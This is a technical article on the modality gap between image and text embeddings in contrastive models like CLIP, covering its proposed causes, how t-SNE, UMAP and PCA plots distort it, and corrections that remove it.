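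They also ran an "embedding-shift experiment" on the trained CLIP, gradually moving the image and text embeddings of 5,000 COCO pairs towards each other. At each step, they rescaled every vector to length one and computed the loss. At CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 between the image and text centroids, and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss.

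This experiment shows only that the gap in this CLIP model is stable under one kind of shift. Training had already adjusted the model's weights to lower the loss, so almost any simple change to the finished embeddings would probably raise it. The best model without a gap might still reach a loss that is just as low or lower.

Fine-tuning is a better test, because the encoders can adapt. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO at six fixed temperatures from 0.01 to 1. Higher temperatures produced smaller final gaps, and at 0.1 and 1 the gap shrank greatly or closed.

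Mismatches also help explain how a gap can grow from 0.04 to 0.75. A model with random weights ranks nearly all captions wrongly, so at first a larger gap lowers the loss. Yaras and colleagues initialised CLIP 100 times and trained each version for ten steps on COCO pairs. The gap grew every time, by about 0.15 on average. In their simplified model, the push that widens the gap is proportional to $\gamma$, so it can amplify a tiny gap but can't open one from exactly zero.

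### Why a correct ranking leaves the gap in place

As training corrects the rankings, closing the gap starts to lower the loss again, but only slightly. In the earlier example with a cat and a dog, the right caption scored 0.64 higher than the wrong one despite a centroid distance of 1.2. At a temperature of 0.01, that gives a loss of about $e^{-64}$, or $10^{-28}$. Closing the gap completely would widen the difference to 1 and lower the loss to about $10^{-44}$. The gradient is similarly tiny, so training does almost nothing to close the gap.

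The same reasoning applies more loosely to CLIP. In the simplified model, the centroid distance is at least $2\gamma$, so CLIP's distance of 0.82 means $\gamma$ is at most 0.41 and $1 - \gamma^2$ is at least 0.83. Closing the gap would therefore have the same effect on the loss as sharpening the similarities by at most 20 per cent.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, analyse the forces on each embedding in more detail. The gradient pulls a caption towards its own image and pushes it away from every image that gives it a share of the probability, in proportion to that share. They describe two phases:

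1. The embeddings start as two tight clusters that are far apart. The captions nearest the images get the largest total share, so the push on them is stronger than the pull, while the reverse holds for the captions furthest away. Each cluster therefore becomes flat in the direction of the gap.
2. All images now have the same coordinate $a$ in that direction and all captions have the same coordinate $b$. The pull on a caption in this direction is proportional to $a - b$, and the push is proportional to $a - b$ times the caption's total share. Once images and captions match one to one, each total share is 1 and the two forces cancel exactly.

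Training then aligns images with their captions in the other directions and leaves the gap unchanged. The proof uses a gradient that does not keep vectors at length one, but simulations on the sphere also ended with a gap and a loss near zero. The assumption about the starting clusters is realistic, because in 50 random initialisations of CLIP the distance between the modalities was much larger than the distances within them.

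A learned temperature slows the closing further. Lowering $\tau$ sharpens the similarities just as closing the gap would, and Yaras and colleagues show that it happens much faster. They prove that, if the rankings stay correct by some fixed margin, the gap after training time $t$ is at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{(\log t)^2}$$

This bound falls only to a quarter of its value between a thousand steps and a million. When they trained CLIP on 2,048 COCO pairs for 10,000 steps, the gap shrank roughly in line with the formula. They also trained models from scratch on COCO with the temperature fixed at higher values, which prevented it from falling:

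| Temperature | Final centroid distance |
|---|---|
| Learned | 0.294 |
| Fixed at 0.04 | 0.122 |
| Fixed at 0.07 | 0.033 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.019 |

### Two encoders, one kind of image

If the encoders and the loss are enough to produce a gap, it should also appear without text. Fahim and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and gave both encoders the same 2,048 photographs. Each pair contained the same photograph twice, so wrong captions could not cause a gap. Before training, they also shifted the second encoder's outputs to overlap with the first's, so that a linear classifier could do no better than chance at identifying which encoder an embedding came from.

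After 1,200 passes through the data, the loss was zero and the classifier was right every time. Fahim and colleagues concluded that the separation comes from contrastive training with two encoders, and proposed calling it the "contrastive gap". But the gap was small, with a reported distance of 0.06 (probably squared) between centroids. When they trained the ordinary CLIP design on 1,000 real image–caption pairs in a three-dimensional joint space, the gap closed. This is probably because ranking 1,000 captions in three dimensions requires using every direction, which isn't necessary in 512 dimensions.

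Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with identical photographs but gave both encoders the same starting weights, and the centroid distance after training was 0.058. When they randomly cropped the second image half of the time, so the two encoders no longer received the same information, the distance rose to 0.265. In this setting, the loss alone produced a slight separation, and missing information produced most of the rest.

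*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports a similar test with handwritten digits. The researchers made two views of each digit by randomly rotating and cropping it and adding noise, then gave one view to each of two small vision transformers. The transformers had the same design and starting weights but were trained separately. The researchers repeated the test at 14 fixed temperatures between 0.01 and 1.

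At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings overlapped at the start but separated almost immediately, ending with a centroid distance of 0.75. A linear classifier could then tell which encoder each embedding came from with 100 per cent accuracy. As the temperature rose, the distance fell steadily to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09, then levelled off. The classifier's accuracy dropped steeply to about 50 per cent around the same temperature. A large gap therefore formed at low temperature even though the encoders had identical starting weights and were given a single kind of image.

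The paper's theoretical explanation looks at what happens to the loss as the temperature approaches zero. Let $a_{ij}$ be the similarity between view $i$ from the first encoder and view $j$ from the second. The loss for view $i$ is then approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i \approx \frac{\max_j a_{ij} - a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

At a low temperature, the contrastive loss for an image is close to zero if the right caption clearly ranks first. If a wrong caption has a similarity of 0.6 and the right one 0.5, the loss at a temperature of 0.01 is about 10. Moving all similarities halfway towards their average leaves the ranking unchanged but reduces this loss to about 5. The same change barely increases the loss for correctly ranked images, as long as their margins remain large compared with the temperature. A low temperature therefore favours similarities that lie close together. If all captions are about equally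 similar to an image, and that similarity is well below 1, they can form a tight cluster at some distance from it.

The argument assumes an irreducible error: the encoders can't rank every match correctly, however long they are trained. With perfect encoders, the two embeddings in every pair could coincide and the loss would still go to zero as the temperature fell, so a gap would have no benefit. The assumption is realistic for captions, since CLIP still ranked a wrong caption first for about 24 per cent of test images after the researchers fine-tuned it on COCO. It is also plausible for the digits, because a rotated, cropped and noisy 1 can look much like another 1.

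The low-temperature limit explains why training reduces the differences between similarities, but not why it does so by separating image and text embeddings. Similarities can also be close together when all embeddings, from both encoders, crowd around a single point with no gap. The early growth that Yaras and colleagues describe may explain the separation, because it amplifies any small gap that already exists.

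The theory also can't explain the result of Fahim and colleagues, whose model had no errors left at the end of training. Errors early in training, followed by a vanishing gradient, could explain that result.

### Captions leave out most of the image

Schrodi and colleagues propose that the main cause is information imbalance, meaning that an image contains much more information than its caption. A photograph of a dog on a beach may have the caption "a dog", "my holiday" or "waves at sunset". The image doesn't determine which details the caption mentions, so the image encoder can't place the image exactly where the caption will be. When matching pairs can't get any closer, the loss can fall further only if non-matching pairs move apart. The loss compares images only with captions, so this pushes the image embeddings and text embeddings away from each other.

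They tested the idea with coloured images of digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures and size. A full caption named the digit and all its attributes, for example "1-thickening-swelling-fractures-large-blue". They trained separate models on captions with different numbers of attributes and kept the images the same. The more attributes the captions named, the smaller the gap and the more accurate the model. With full captions the gap closed, even though the models had started with a large one.

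This result shows that a cone at the start of training does not always leave a gap at the end. It also limits the claim that contrastive training with two encoders always produces a gap, although these models had low-dimensional joint spaces, where gaps close more easily.

The same pattern appeared with real captions. Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on about nine million image–caption pairs from the web, one with the full captions, one with a random half of each caption and one with a random quarter. The model with full captions had the smallest gap. Existing models give less direct support. For CLIP models trained on a medium-sized web collection, the centroid distance on COCO was 0.77 without filtering and between 0.48 and 0.70 after various methods removed unsuitable pairs. Filtering also changes which images remain, so better captions may not be the only reason the distance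 fell.

Schrodi and colleagues then took the model trained on full captions and fine-tuned it on quarter captions, which made the right answer less certain. They did this once with an adjustable temperature and once with the temperature frozen. Both versions' predictions became less confident by a similar amount, but the version with the frozen temperature developed a much larger gap. The simplified model predicts this because a gap and a higher temperature have the same effect on the loss.

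This explanation is hard to apply to the original CLIP. If training had favoured less decisive choices overall, the learned temperature could have stayed higher, but it fell to the lowest value the designers allowed. Schrodi and colleagues suggest that a gap is more flexible because it can make the model less certain about some images than others, whereas the temperature affects all images equally. Their experiments don't test this suggestion directly.

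The digit experiment with two encoders shows that one side does not need to contain less information than the other for the gap to form, since both views went through the same random changes and neither was systematically poorer. In both experiments, a perfect match was impossible for some pairs. Uncertainty about the right match may therefore be the more general cause, with incomplete captions as its most common form.

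### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of the explanations describe different stages of training and can all be true. Random weights put the encoders' outputs in separate cones. Early errors push them further apart, and incomplete captions mean that some errors remain. A low temperature increases the penalty for those errors, and once the other rankings are correct, the gradient is too weak to close the gap. Two claims are harder to reconcile with this account.

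Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, argue that the cone effect is irrelevant to the gap. They prove for an idealised distribution that the gap is zero when the loss reaches its minimum, even if each modality remains in a cone. They attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which images and captions each end up in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full joint space. If these subspaces are different, the angle between the average image and average caption directions can't be smaller than the smallest angle between the subspaces.

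Their proof concerns the best possible arrangement, however, and training may stop well before reaching it. Chowers and colleagues started simulations with equal variance in every direction and still obtained a gap, so collapse at the start isn't necessary for a gap to form. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because in Chowers and colleagues' account the first phase of training flattens each cluster in the direction of the gap, which is a loss of one dimension.

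The second claim is that even the best possible arrangement has a gap if some pairs contradict each other. Schrodi and colleagues illustrated this with two images and two captions on a circle. Each right pair occurred twice in the data and each wrong pair once. A search over all positions in 6-degree steps found the lowest loss with the images at 0 and 42 degrees and their captions at 276 and 126 degrees, which puts the image and caption centroids about 1.2 apart.

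But other arrangements have the same minimum loss. With these proportions, the loss is lowest when each correct pair's similarity exceeds the incorrect pair's by $\tau \log 2$, and the reported angles imply a temperature of 1. At that temperature, placing each image exactly on its caption, with the two pairs about 72 degrees apart, gives the same difference without a gap. Contradictory pairs therefore allow a gap at the minimum but don't require one, and the starting position may determine which arrangement training reaches.

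Something similar holds for SigLIP. Lowering every similarity by the same amount would change its pair-by-pair loss, but SigLIP also learns a bias that can offset this. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) proves that many different arrangements of embeddings bring the loss to zero when the temperature and bias are trainable, and uses this to explain the gap in both SigLIP and CLIP.

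A plot can show two clouds even when all the data comes from one modality. The same photographs can form two clouds because they went through two different networks, and two views of the same digits can separate because of the temperature. Separate clouds of images and captions are therefore not evidence that the model represents pictures and language in fundamentally different ways. Plotting the model's embeddings before training is a useful control. If the clouds are already separate, that separation can't reflect anything the model has learned about images or text.

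Overlapping clouds don't show that a model matches images and captions well, either. In the 2026 study with digits, the researchers also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with a temperature of 0.7. The centroid distance fell to 0.02, and a linear classifier could no longer separate images from captions. But the model ranked the right caption first for only 50 per cent of images, compared with 76 per cent for a model fine-tuned with a learned temperature of about 0.01, whose centroid distance was 0.88.

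## What does a two-dimensional plot do to the gap?

The gap between image and text embeddings exists in the full joint space, but how wide it looks in a two-dimensional plot depends heavily on the plotting method. t-SNE and UMAP arrange points by their nearest neighbours and keep little information about longer distances. PCA usually keeps the gap close to its true width, but it can shrink differences in content until they almost disappear. The same embeddings can therefore appear as two distant clusters, two parallel stripes or one mixed cluster.

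### How t-SNE makes a picture

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) first turns distances into neighbour probabilities. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the full space, then

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Each point has its own width $\sigma_i$, which sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user chooses a perplexity, roughly the effective number of neighbours per point, and t-SNE adjusts each $\sigma_i$ to match it, so points in crowded regions get smaller widths than isolated points. For $n$ points, t-SNE then combines the two conditional probabilities for each pair into $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$.

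The second step places the points on the page at positions $y_i$ and computes a similar quantity there:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE moves the points to lower the sum of $p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$ over all pairs. Two close neighbours have a large $p_{ij}$, so drawing them far apart raises the sum a lot. For a distant pair $p_{ij}$ is almost zero, and its term stays almost zero whether the plot puts the points 5 units apart or 50.

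The first formula also discards information about how strongly groups separate. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Suppose two pairs of points have a squared distance of 1 within each pair and 4 between the pairs, so points in different pairs are twice as far apart as points in the same pair. Adding 99 to every squared distance makes the distances 10 within pairs and about 10.15 between them. The pairs are then barely separated, but t-SNE has exactly the same solutions for both sets of distances.

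Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) generalise this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no separation. They prove that for any clustered dataset there is another with the same t-SNE solutions but a silhouette score as close to 0 as one likes. They also built such an "impostor" for a set of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was practically indistinguishable from the original.

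t-SNE can still help find groups. Earlier proofs show that sufficiently well-separated clusters appear in the plot. t-SNE also ignores any constant added to all squared distances, which can help filter out noise in high dimensions. But the empty space between two clouds in the plot doesn't show how strongly they are separated in the original space.

Outliers and central points can also make a t-SNE plot misleading. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudsters whose data lay far from everyone else's. PCA kept most of the fraudsters apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with ordinary users. In another test, they sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall average. That point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but not from the PCA plot. An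 unusual caption may therefore look ordinary in a t-SNE plot, and a few points close to all the others can change the whole plot.

### How UMAP makes a picture

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe their method as two stages, a graph and a layout. The graph links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k = 15$ by default. If $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour, the link from $i$ to $j$ has the weight

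$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

with $\sigma_i$ chosen so that the weights of all $k$ links add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is.

With $k = 4$, neighbours at distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 get weights of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Neighbours at 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 get the same weights, as do neighbours at 10, 11, 12 and 13. A point in a dense region and a point in a sparse one can therefore have links with identical weights, and the layout stage receives only the weighted links.

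That stage pulls linked points together in proportion to the weights of their links and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. Once points are far apart, the push weakens roughly with the cube of the distance. If no links join two groups, nothing pulls them towards each other, and the distance between them depends on the starting positions, the settings and the number of steps.

The relative size of the clouds is no more reliable. In *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science*, Chau, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran UMAP on two clusters with equal numbers of points, one dense and one sparse, and the plot showed them at similar sizes. The researchers made the difference visible by colouring each point according to its average distance to its neighbours in the original space. The same colouring would show whether a model spreads images more widely than captions.

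UMAP and t-SNE are closely related. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), varying one t-SNE setting, the strength of attraction between points, produces a range of plots that includes UMAP's. McInnes and colleagues argue that UMAP captures more large-scale structure than t-SNE, but they advise against relying on it when that structure is the main interest. They also warn that its plots can show patterns that are only noise, especially with small samples.

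Such warnings have not changed practice much. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve those distances.

### A toy model with a gap of 0.82

The simplified model of Yaras and colleagues is small enough to calculate by hand, so it can show what each method does to a known gap. Here the image and caption of pair $i$ share one content vector $s_i$, and $g$ replaces $\gamma$:

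$$x_i = (g,\; \sqrt{1-g^2}\,s_i), \qquad y_i = (-g,\; \sqrt{1-g^2}\,s_i)$$

Setting $g = 0.41$ gives a centroid distance of 0.82, as in CLIP, provided the content averages out to zero. If $c$ is the cosine between the content of two items, the similarities are

- image and image: $g^2 + (1-g^2)\,c = 0.17 + 0.83\,c$
- image and caption: $-g^2 + (1-g^2)\,c = -0.17 + 0.83\,c$

An image and its own caption have $c = 1$, so their cosine is 0.66. Another image is closer to the first image than the caption is if the two images' content cosine exceeds about 0.60.

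For unrelated content ($c = 0$), two images are 1.29 apart, and an image and a caption are 1.53 apart, which is 18 per cent further. The silhouette score of the two modalities is 0.16, and the average cosines reported for CLIP give a score of roughly 0.2. The separation is modest by this score, although one coordinate distinguishes every image from every caption.

### The toy model in PCA

If there are equal numbers of images and captions, the modality coordinate has a variance of $g^2 = 0.168$ and content accounts for the remaining 0.832. If the content variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, each has 0.0083, about a twentieth of the modality variance. Modality is therefore the first principal component, with 17 per cent of the total variance. The second component is one of the content directions and adds 0.8 per cent.

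The plot shows two vertical stripes 0.82 apart, one of images and one of captions. Each image is at the same height as its caption, so the lines joining the pairs are parallel. The plot preserves the width of the gap but shrinks the distances within each stripe. Two unrelated images that are 1.29 apart in the full space are typically about 0.13 apart in the plot. An image therefore appears much closer to an unrelated image than to its own caption, although the caption is closer in the full space.

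Removing the modality axis from the toy model wouldn't make the content visible in a two-dimensional plot, because the content varies equally along 100 directions and any two of them hold only 2 per cent of its variance. *MatBind* (2026), which trains a contrastive model on materials data, seems to be a real example. The first two principal components of its embeddings showed no clear clusters, which the paper attributes to contrastive training spreading information over all dimensions. Most embeddings spread their variance less evenly than the toy model does, so a PCA plot of one modality will often show more of the content.

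PCA can also hide the gap when the two modalities have very different numbers of points. If a fraction $f$ of the points are texts, the variance of the modality coordinate is $4f(1-f)\,g^2$. With 5,000 photographs and ten class names, this variance is 0.0013, which is less than the variance along any content direction. The first two axes then show only content, and the class names appear in the middle of the photographs even though the gap is still 0.82. In the toy model, this happens when there is less than about one text for every 80 images. In a real model with a few strong content directions, it could happen with a less extreme imbalance.

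### The toy model as a neighbour graph

What a neighbour graph makes of the same points depends on how similar the images are to one another. Take 5,000 pairs with random, unrelated content first. Content cosines then rarely stray far from zero, and 0.60 is about six standard deviations away, so the nearest neighbour of practically every image is its own caption. The other links go to images, because an unrelated caption would need a content cosine about 0.40 higher than an image to be equally close. In UMAP the caption gets a weight of 1 and the other links share the rest:

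| Neighbours $k$ | Share of an image's link weight that goes to its caption |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 15 | 26% |
| 100 | 15% |

The links to captions pull the two modalities towards each other, while most of the other links keep points of the same modality close together. Whether the plot shows one cloud or two may therefore depend on $k$.

Now suppose the collection contains many similar scenes, so that every image has at least $k$ others with a content cosine above 0.60. No caption then appears in an image's neighbour list, and by symmetry no image appears in a caption's, so the graph splits into two halves with no links between them. If $g$ rises from 0.41 to 0.90, the gap widens from 0.82 to 1.80, but all distances within a modality shrink by the same factor and every link keeps its weight. UMAP's layout stage receives the same graph in both cases, so the distance between the clouds in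 the plot doesn't measure the gap.

CLIP probably resembles the second case. In Role and colleagues' mixed searches, nearly all the other images ranked ahead of the first caption, so an image's 15 or even 100 nearest neighbours would rarely include a caption. A joint UMAP plot of such a model can show that images and captions are not near neighbours, but not how far apart they are.

People often use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions before running t-SNE, as Bergam and colleagues note, and this can turn the first case into the second. If PCA keeps 50 directions of the toy model, these are the modality direction and 49 content directions. An image and its caption are still 0.82 apart, but the typical distance between unrelated images falls from 1.29 to 0.90. Hundreds of the other 4,999 images may then be closer to an image than its caption, which was previously its nearest neighbour. Using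 PCA for the starting layout has a milder effect. It places images and captions on opposite sides before t-SNE moves any points.

### Tools for cross-modal embeddings

Several tools are designed to show images and texts together more faithfully. They differ in what they preserve, and some remove the gap from the plot without changing the embeddings.

*Exploring and Analysing the Latent Space of CLIP-like Models* introduces Amumo, an interactive tool that draws a line between each image and its caption and shows a heatmap next to the scatter plot. The heatmap has a row and a column for every item, and the colour of each cell shows the cosine similarity of two items in the full space. One block compares images with images, one compares captions with captions, and two compare images with captions. For 100 COCO pairs in CLIP, the two same-modality blocks were clearly brighter, which shows the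 gap without any dimension reduction. In the toy model, those blocks would average about 0.17 and the mixed blocks about −0.17, with matching pairs forming a bright diagonal at 0.66 in each mixed block.

The heatmap also showed details that a scatter plot can hide. For example, in a set of prompts and generated images, vague captions such as "crystal" were about equally similar to every image. The heatmap's drawback is its size, because 5,000 pairs would need 100 million cells.

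The Amumo paper also describes a way to close the gap only visually. The method fits UMAP to the images alone, then places each caption near the images most similar to it. Captions are compared only with images when they are placed, so the gap has no effect. In the toy model, every caption would land on its own image. With 5,000 COCO pairs in CLIP, images and captions overlapped and most lines joining pairs stayed within a cluster, but many still crossed the plot. A long line can mean that the pair has low similarity in CLIP or that the projection has misplaced it. The method itself produces the overlap, so the overlap is not evidence of a small gap.

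*ModalChorus* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) builds the correction into a method called Modal Fusion Map. The method divides each distance by the average for its type (image to image, text to text or image to text), which cancels most of the gap. A small neural network then learns positions that preserve these scaled distances and the order of the image-to-text distances.

They evaluated it with trustworthiness, a score for how many false neighbours a plot creates:

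$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \in U_i}\bigl(r(i,j) - k\bigr)$$

Here $U_i$ contains the points that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ in the plot but not in the full space, and $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ among the true neighbours of $i$. A perfect plot scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. A companion score, continuity, falls when true neighbours are no longer neighbours in the plot. The test projected 500 COCO images with 80 category names, using 30 neighbours, and averaged the results over 500 random samples.

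| Method | Trustworthiness within a modality | Trustworthiness between modalities |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.730 | 0.918 |
| t-SNE | 0.910 | 0.929 |
| Modal Fusion Map | 0.876 | 0.959 |

Modal Fusion Map was best between modalities, and t-SNE was best within them. The PCA and t-SNE plots are worse than their high scores in the last column suggest. Ye and colleagues point out that the two clouds lie so far apart that the distances between images and texts look almost equal, even if their order is right. The test may also be lenient, since 30 names are more than a third of the 80.

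Another tool, *AKRMap* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), colours the plot by how well each image matches its text. It draws one point for each pair of prompt and generated image, then estimates the match score across the plot from nearby points. A neural network learns to position the points so that these estimates are accurate, with a t-SNE term to preserve neighbours. The researchers trained it on more than 430,000 generated images and tested it on 3,700 others. The table gives results for HPSv2, a score that predicts which images people prefer for a prompt.

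| Method | Average error of the estimated score | Trustworthiness (30 neighbours) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| t-SNE | 1.44 | 0.88 |
| UMAP | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| AKRMap | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The first three methods have practically the same error despite large differences in trustworthiness, so preserving neighbours better did not make the score easier to map. AKRMap reduced the error by about 43 per cent and preserved neighbours slightly less well than t-SNE and UMAP. Its plots have smooth regions of high and low scores partly because the method is trained to arrange points that way. These regions help to find groups of prompts on which a generator does badly, but they don't show that the embedding space is equally smooth.

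### Plots with measurements beside them

Some researchers use the plot only as an illustration and measure the gap separately. Xu and Leiva (2025), in *Multimodal Representation Alignment for Cross-modal Information Retrieval*, compared CLIP, two other multimodal models and three combinations of separately trained image and text encoders. They drew t-SNE plots of 2,000 samples from each dataset. They judged, apparently by eye, that PCA captured the structure poorly and that UMAP "also failed to preserve the geometric structure". They calculated the centroid distances in the original dimensions and printed them on the plots.

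They also computed the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the image embeddings would have to move for their distribution to match that of the text embeddings. On COCO it was 42 for BLIP, 60 for CLIP and 76 for Meta-Transformer, a model trained without image–text pairs. In a search among 1,000 images, cosine similarity ranked the right image first for 67 per cent of captions with BLIP, 49 per cent with CLIP and none with Meta-Transformer. Meta-Transformer was therefore of no use for matching, although its distribution gap was close to CLIP's. Every image–text pair they examined had a cosine similarity above 0.9 in Meta-Transformer, so its embeddings lie close together whatever their content.

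Full-space distances also need care, because they depend on vector length. In Xu and Leiva's tests, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity gave very different search results for CLIP, which could not happen if all vectors had length one. Differences in length may therefore explain some of the differences between models. *Multimodal Data Curation Through Ranked Retrieval* (2026) shows t-SNE plots before and after an added network, and a table of gap distances. For images, the gap falls from 29.09 to 0.086 in one comparison and from 0.265 to 0.086 in another. The first drop could be mostly a change of scale, so a table like this should also give the typical distance within each modality.

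Other recent papers still use the plot as evidence. *Model Distribution-Aware Multimodal Dataset Distillation* (2026) reports "strong cross-modal alignment" based on a t-SNE plot where real images and texts form interleaved clusters. The plot also includes embeddings of two artificial datasets. Because t-SNE positions each point relative to the others, removing one dataset could rearrange the rest. Interleaved clusters also don't show that each image lies near its own text. By contrast, *InfoCIR* (2026), an image-search tool that displays CLIP embeddings with UMAP, warns users not to interpret distances and directions in its plot.

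### How to check a plot

The following checks are quick once the embeddings are available, and most also work on someone else's plot if the authors have released their data.

1. **Measure distances in the full space.** Compute the gap measures described earlier, at least the centroid distance and the average cosines. Scale all vectors to length one first, or report their lengths. If these figures and the plot disagree about the size of the gap, trust the figures.

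2. **Vary the seed and the settings.** Run t-SNE or UMAP with at least five random seeds and with neighbour counts or perplexities from about 5 to 100. Features that come and go are products of the layout. A stable feature can still mislead, because every run starts from the same distances and discards the same information. UMAP's minimum-distance setting mainly changes how tightly points pack together. For PCA, report the variance on each axis and repeat the plot with equal numbers of images and texts.

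3. **Draw lines between pairs.** A random sample of one or two hundred pairs keeps the lines legible. Colour them by the pair's true cosine, so that a long line between similar items reveals an error in the projection. In PCA a line is never longer than the true distance. In t-SNE and UMAP its length means little, but it still shows whether a caption landed in the same cluster as its image.

4. **Score how well the plot preserves neighbours.** Compute trustworthiness and continuity separately within and between modalities, since a joint score can be high when nearly all neighbours belong to the same modality. It also helps to examine the neighbour graph before the layout. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, define a point's precision as the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label. They use it with class labels, but modality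 works as a label too. If precision is 1 for every point, no links join images and texts, and the width of the space between the clouds carries no information. If the links do cross between modalities but the plot shows two distant clouds, the layout has created the separation.

5. **Repeat the plot with random weights.** Pass the same images and captions through an untrained copy of the model and use the same settings. Two clouds will usually appear here as well, because of the cone effect. Compare the full-space figures too, because t-SNE and UMAP may draw a small gap and a large one alike.

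6. **Plot each modality separately.** In a joint PCA plot, modality can use up the first axis. In a separate plot both axes are available for content, and groups that were squeezed into a stripe may become visible. As with colour maps from separate PCAs, the same position in both plots doesn't imply similar content. To compare the plots, give matching topics the same colour and check whether the same topics lie close together in both plots, then confirm it with full-space distances.

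## What changes when the gap is removed before plotting?

Subtracting each modality's average embedding makes images and captions overlap in a plot, whether or not the model matches them well. It preserves distances within each modality but changes the distances between images and captions. Removing the gap clearly improves searches that rank images and texts in the same list. It helps little when all the candidates are captions, and some ways of removing it make search results much worse.

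### Making content visible

People remove the modality gap either to make a plot show content instead of modality or to improve the model. The first goal is much easier to achieve.

With equal numbers of images and captions, the covariance matrix that PCA analyses is

$$C = \frac{C_x + C_y}{2} + \frac{g\,g^{\top}}{4}, \qquad g = \mu_x - \mu_y$$

Here $C_x$ and $C_y$ are the covariance matrices of the images and the captions, and $g$ is the gap vector, which points from the caption centroid to the image centroid. Subtracting each modality's mean removes the last term and leaves the others unchanged. In the original CLIP, that term has a variance of $0.82^2/4$, or 0.17, while the variance within each modality is about 0.5. The gap therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total variance, usually along the first axis, and that axis can then show content once the gap is removed. Removing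 the gap also reduces the total variance, so an axis that captured 3 per cent of it now captures 4 per cent, although the content is unchanged.

Any two sets of vectors share a centroid once each set's own mean is subtracted, so the overlap in the corrected plot is guaranteed. Captions of different photographs would overlap the images too. Lines between matching pairs are still informative, because the subtraction doesn't force an image to land near its own caption.

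The means can also reflect what the images and captions are about. If a collection has photographs of dogs and captions about many subjects, the image mean includes whatever the dog photographs have in common. Subtracting the means moves these photographs to the middle of the captions, far from the captions about dogs. It is safer to estimate both means from matching image-caption pairs.

### What each correction preserves

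The table describes the usual corrections before any rescaling to length one.

| Correction | Distances within a modality | Distances between images and captions |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's mean | Unchanged | Change, and rankings can change |
| Shift along the gap vector | Unchanged | Change, and rankings can change |
| Shift captions at right angles to their own variation | Unchanged | Change, but each image ranks the captions as before |
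| Rotate captions onto images | Unchanged | Change, and rankings can change |
| Delete separating coordinates | Shrink where items differ in those coordinates | Shrink by unequal amounts |
| Spectral embedding | Replaced | Replaced |
| Optimal transport | Change for the items that move | Change, and rankings can change |

A full shift moves both centroids to their midpoint, so before rescaling it gives the same picture as subtracting the means. Rescaling makes the two pictures differ. The table shows this for the earlier cat and dog example, where each caption differed from its photo only in the sign of the first coordinate.

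| Correction | Cat photo | Dog photo | Cosine between the photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 |
| Full shift, then rescaling | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Mean subtraction, then rescaling | (0, 0.71, −0.71) | (0, −0.71, 0.71) | −1 |

After either correction, each caption coincides with its photo. Subtracting the mean also makes the two photos opposite each other, as it always does when there are only two, while the other correction puts them at right angles. In a large collection, subtracting the mean lowers the average cosine within a modality to about zero.

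**Shifting at right angles.** Chowers and colleagues use a shift that keeps the ranking of captions. Suppose $v$ is a direction in which all captions have the same value, so $v \cdot y_j$ is the same for every caption $y_j$. Moving the captions by $\alpha v$ changes the squared distance from an image $x$ to caption $j$ by

$$2\alpha\, v \cdot (y_j - x) + \alpha^2 \|v\|^2$$

Shifting an image along a direction in which the captions do not vary changes its similarity to every caption by the same amount, so its nearest caption stays nearest. Removing the part of the gap vector that lies along the captions' principal components gives such a direction. In a 512-dimensional space, more than 512 captions will normally vary in every direction, so the guarantee then holds only approximately. The shift can also change the order in which a caption ranks the images.

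The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings captions as close as possible to their own images. It needs matched image-caption pairs, and it can't correct a difference in shape between the two groups because it keeps lengths and angles within each modality.

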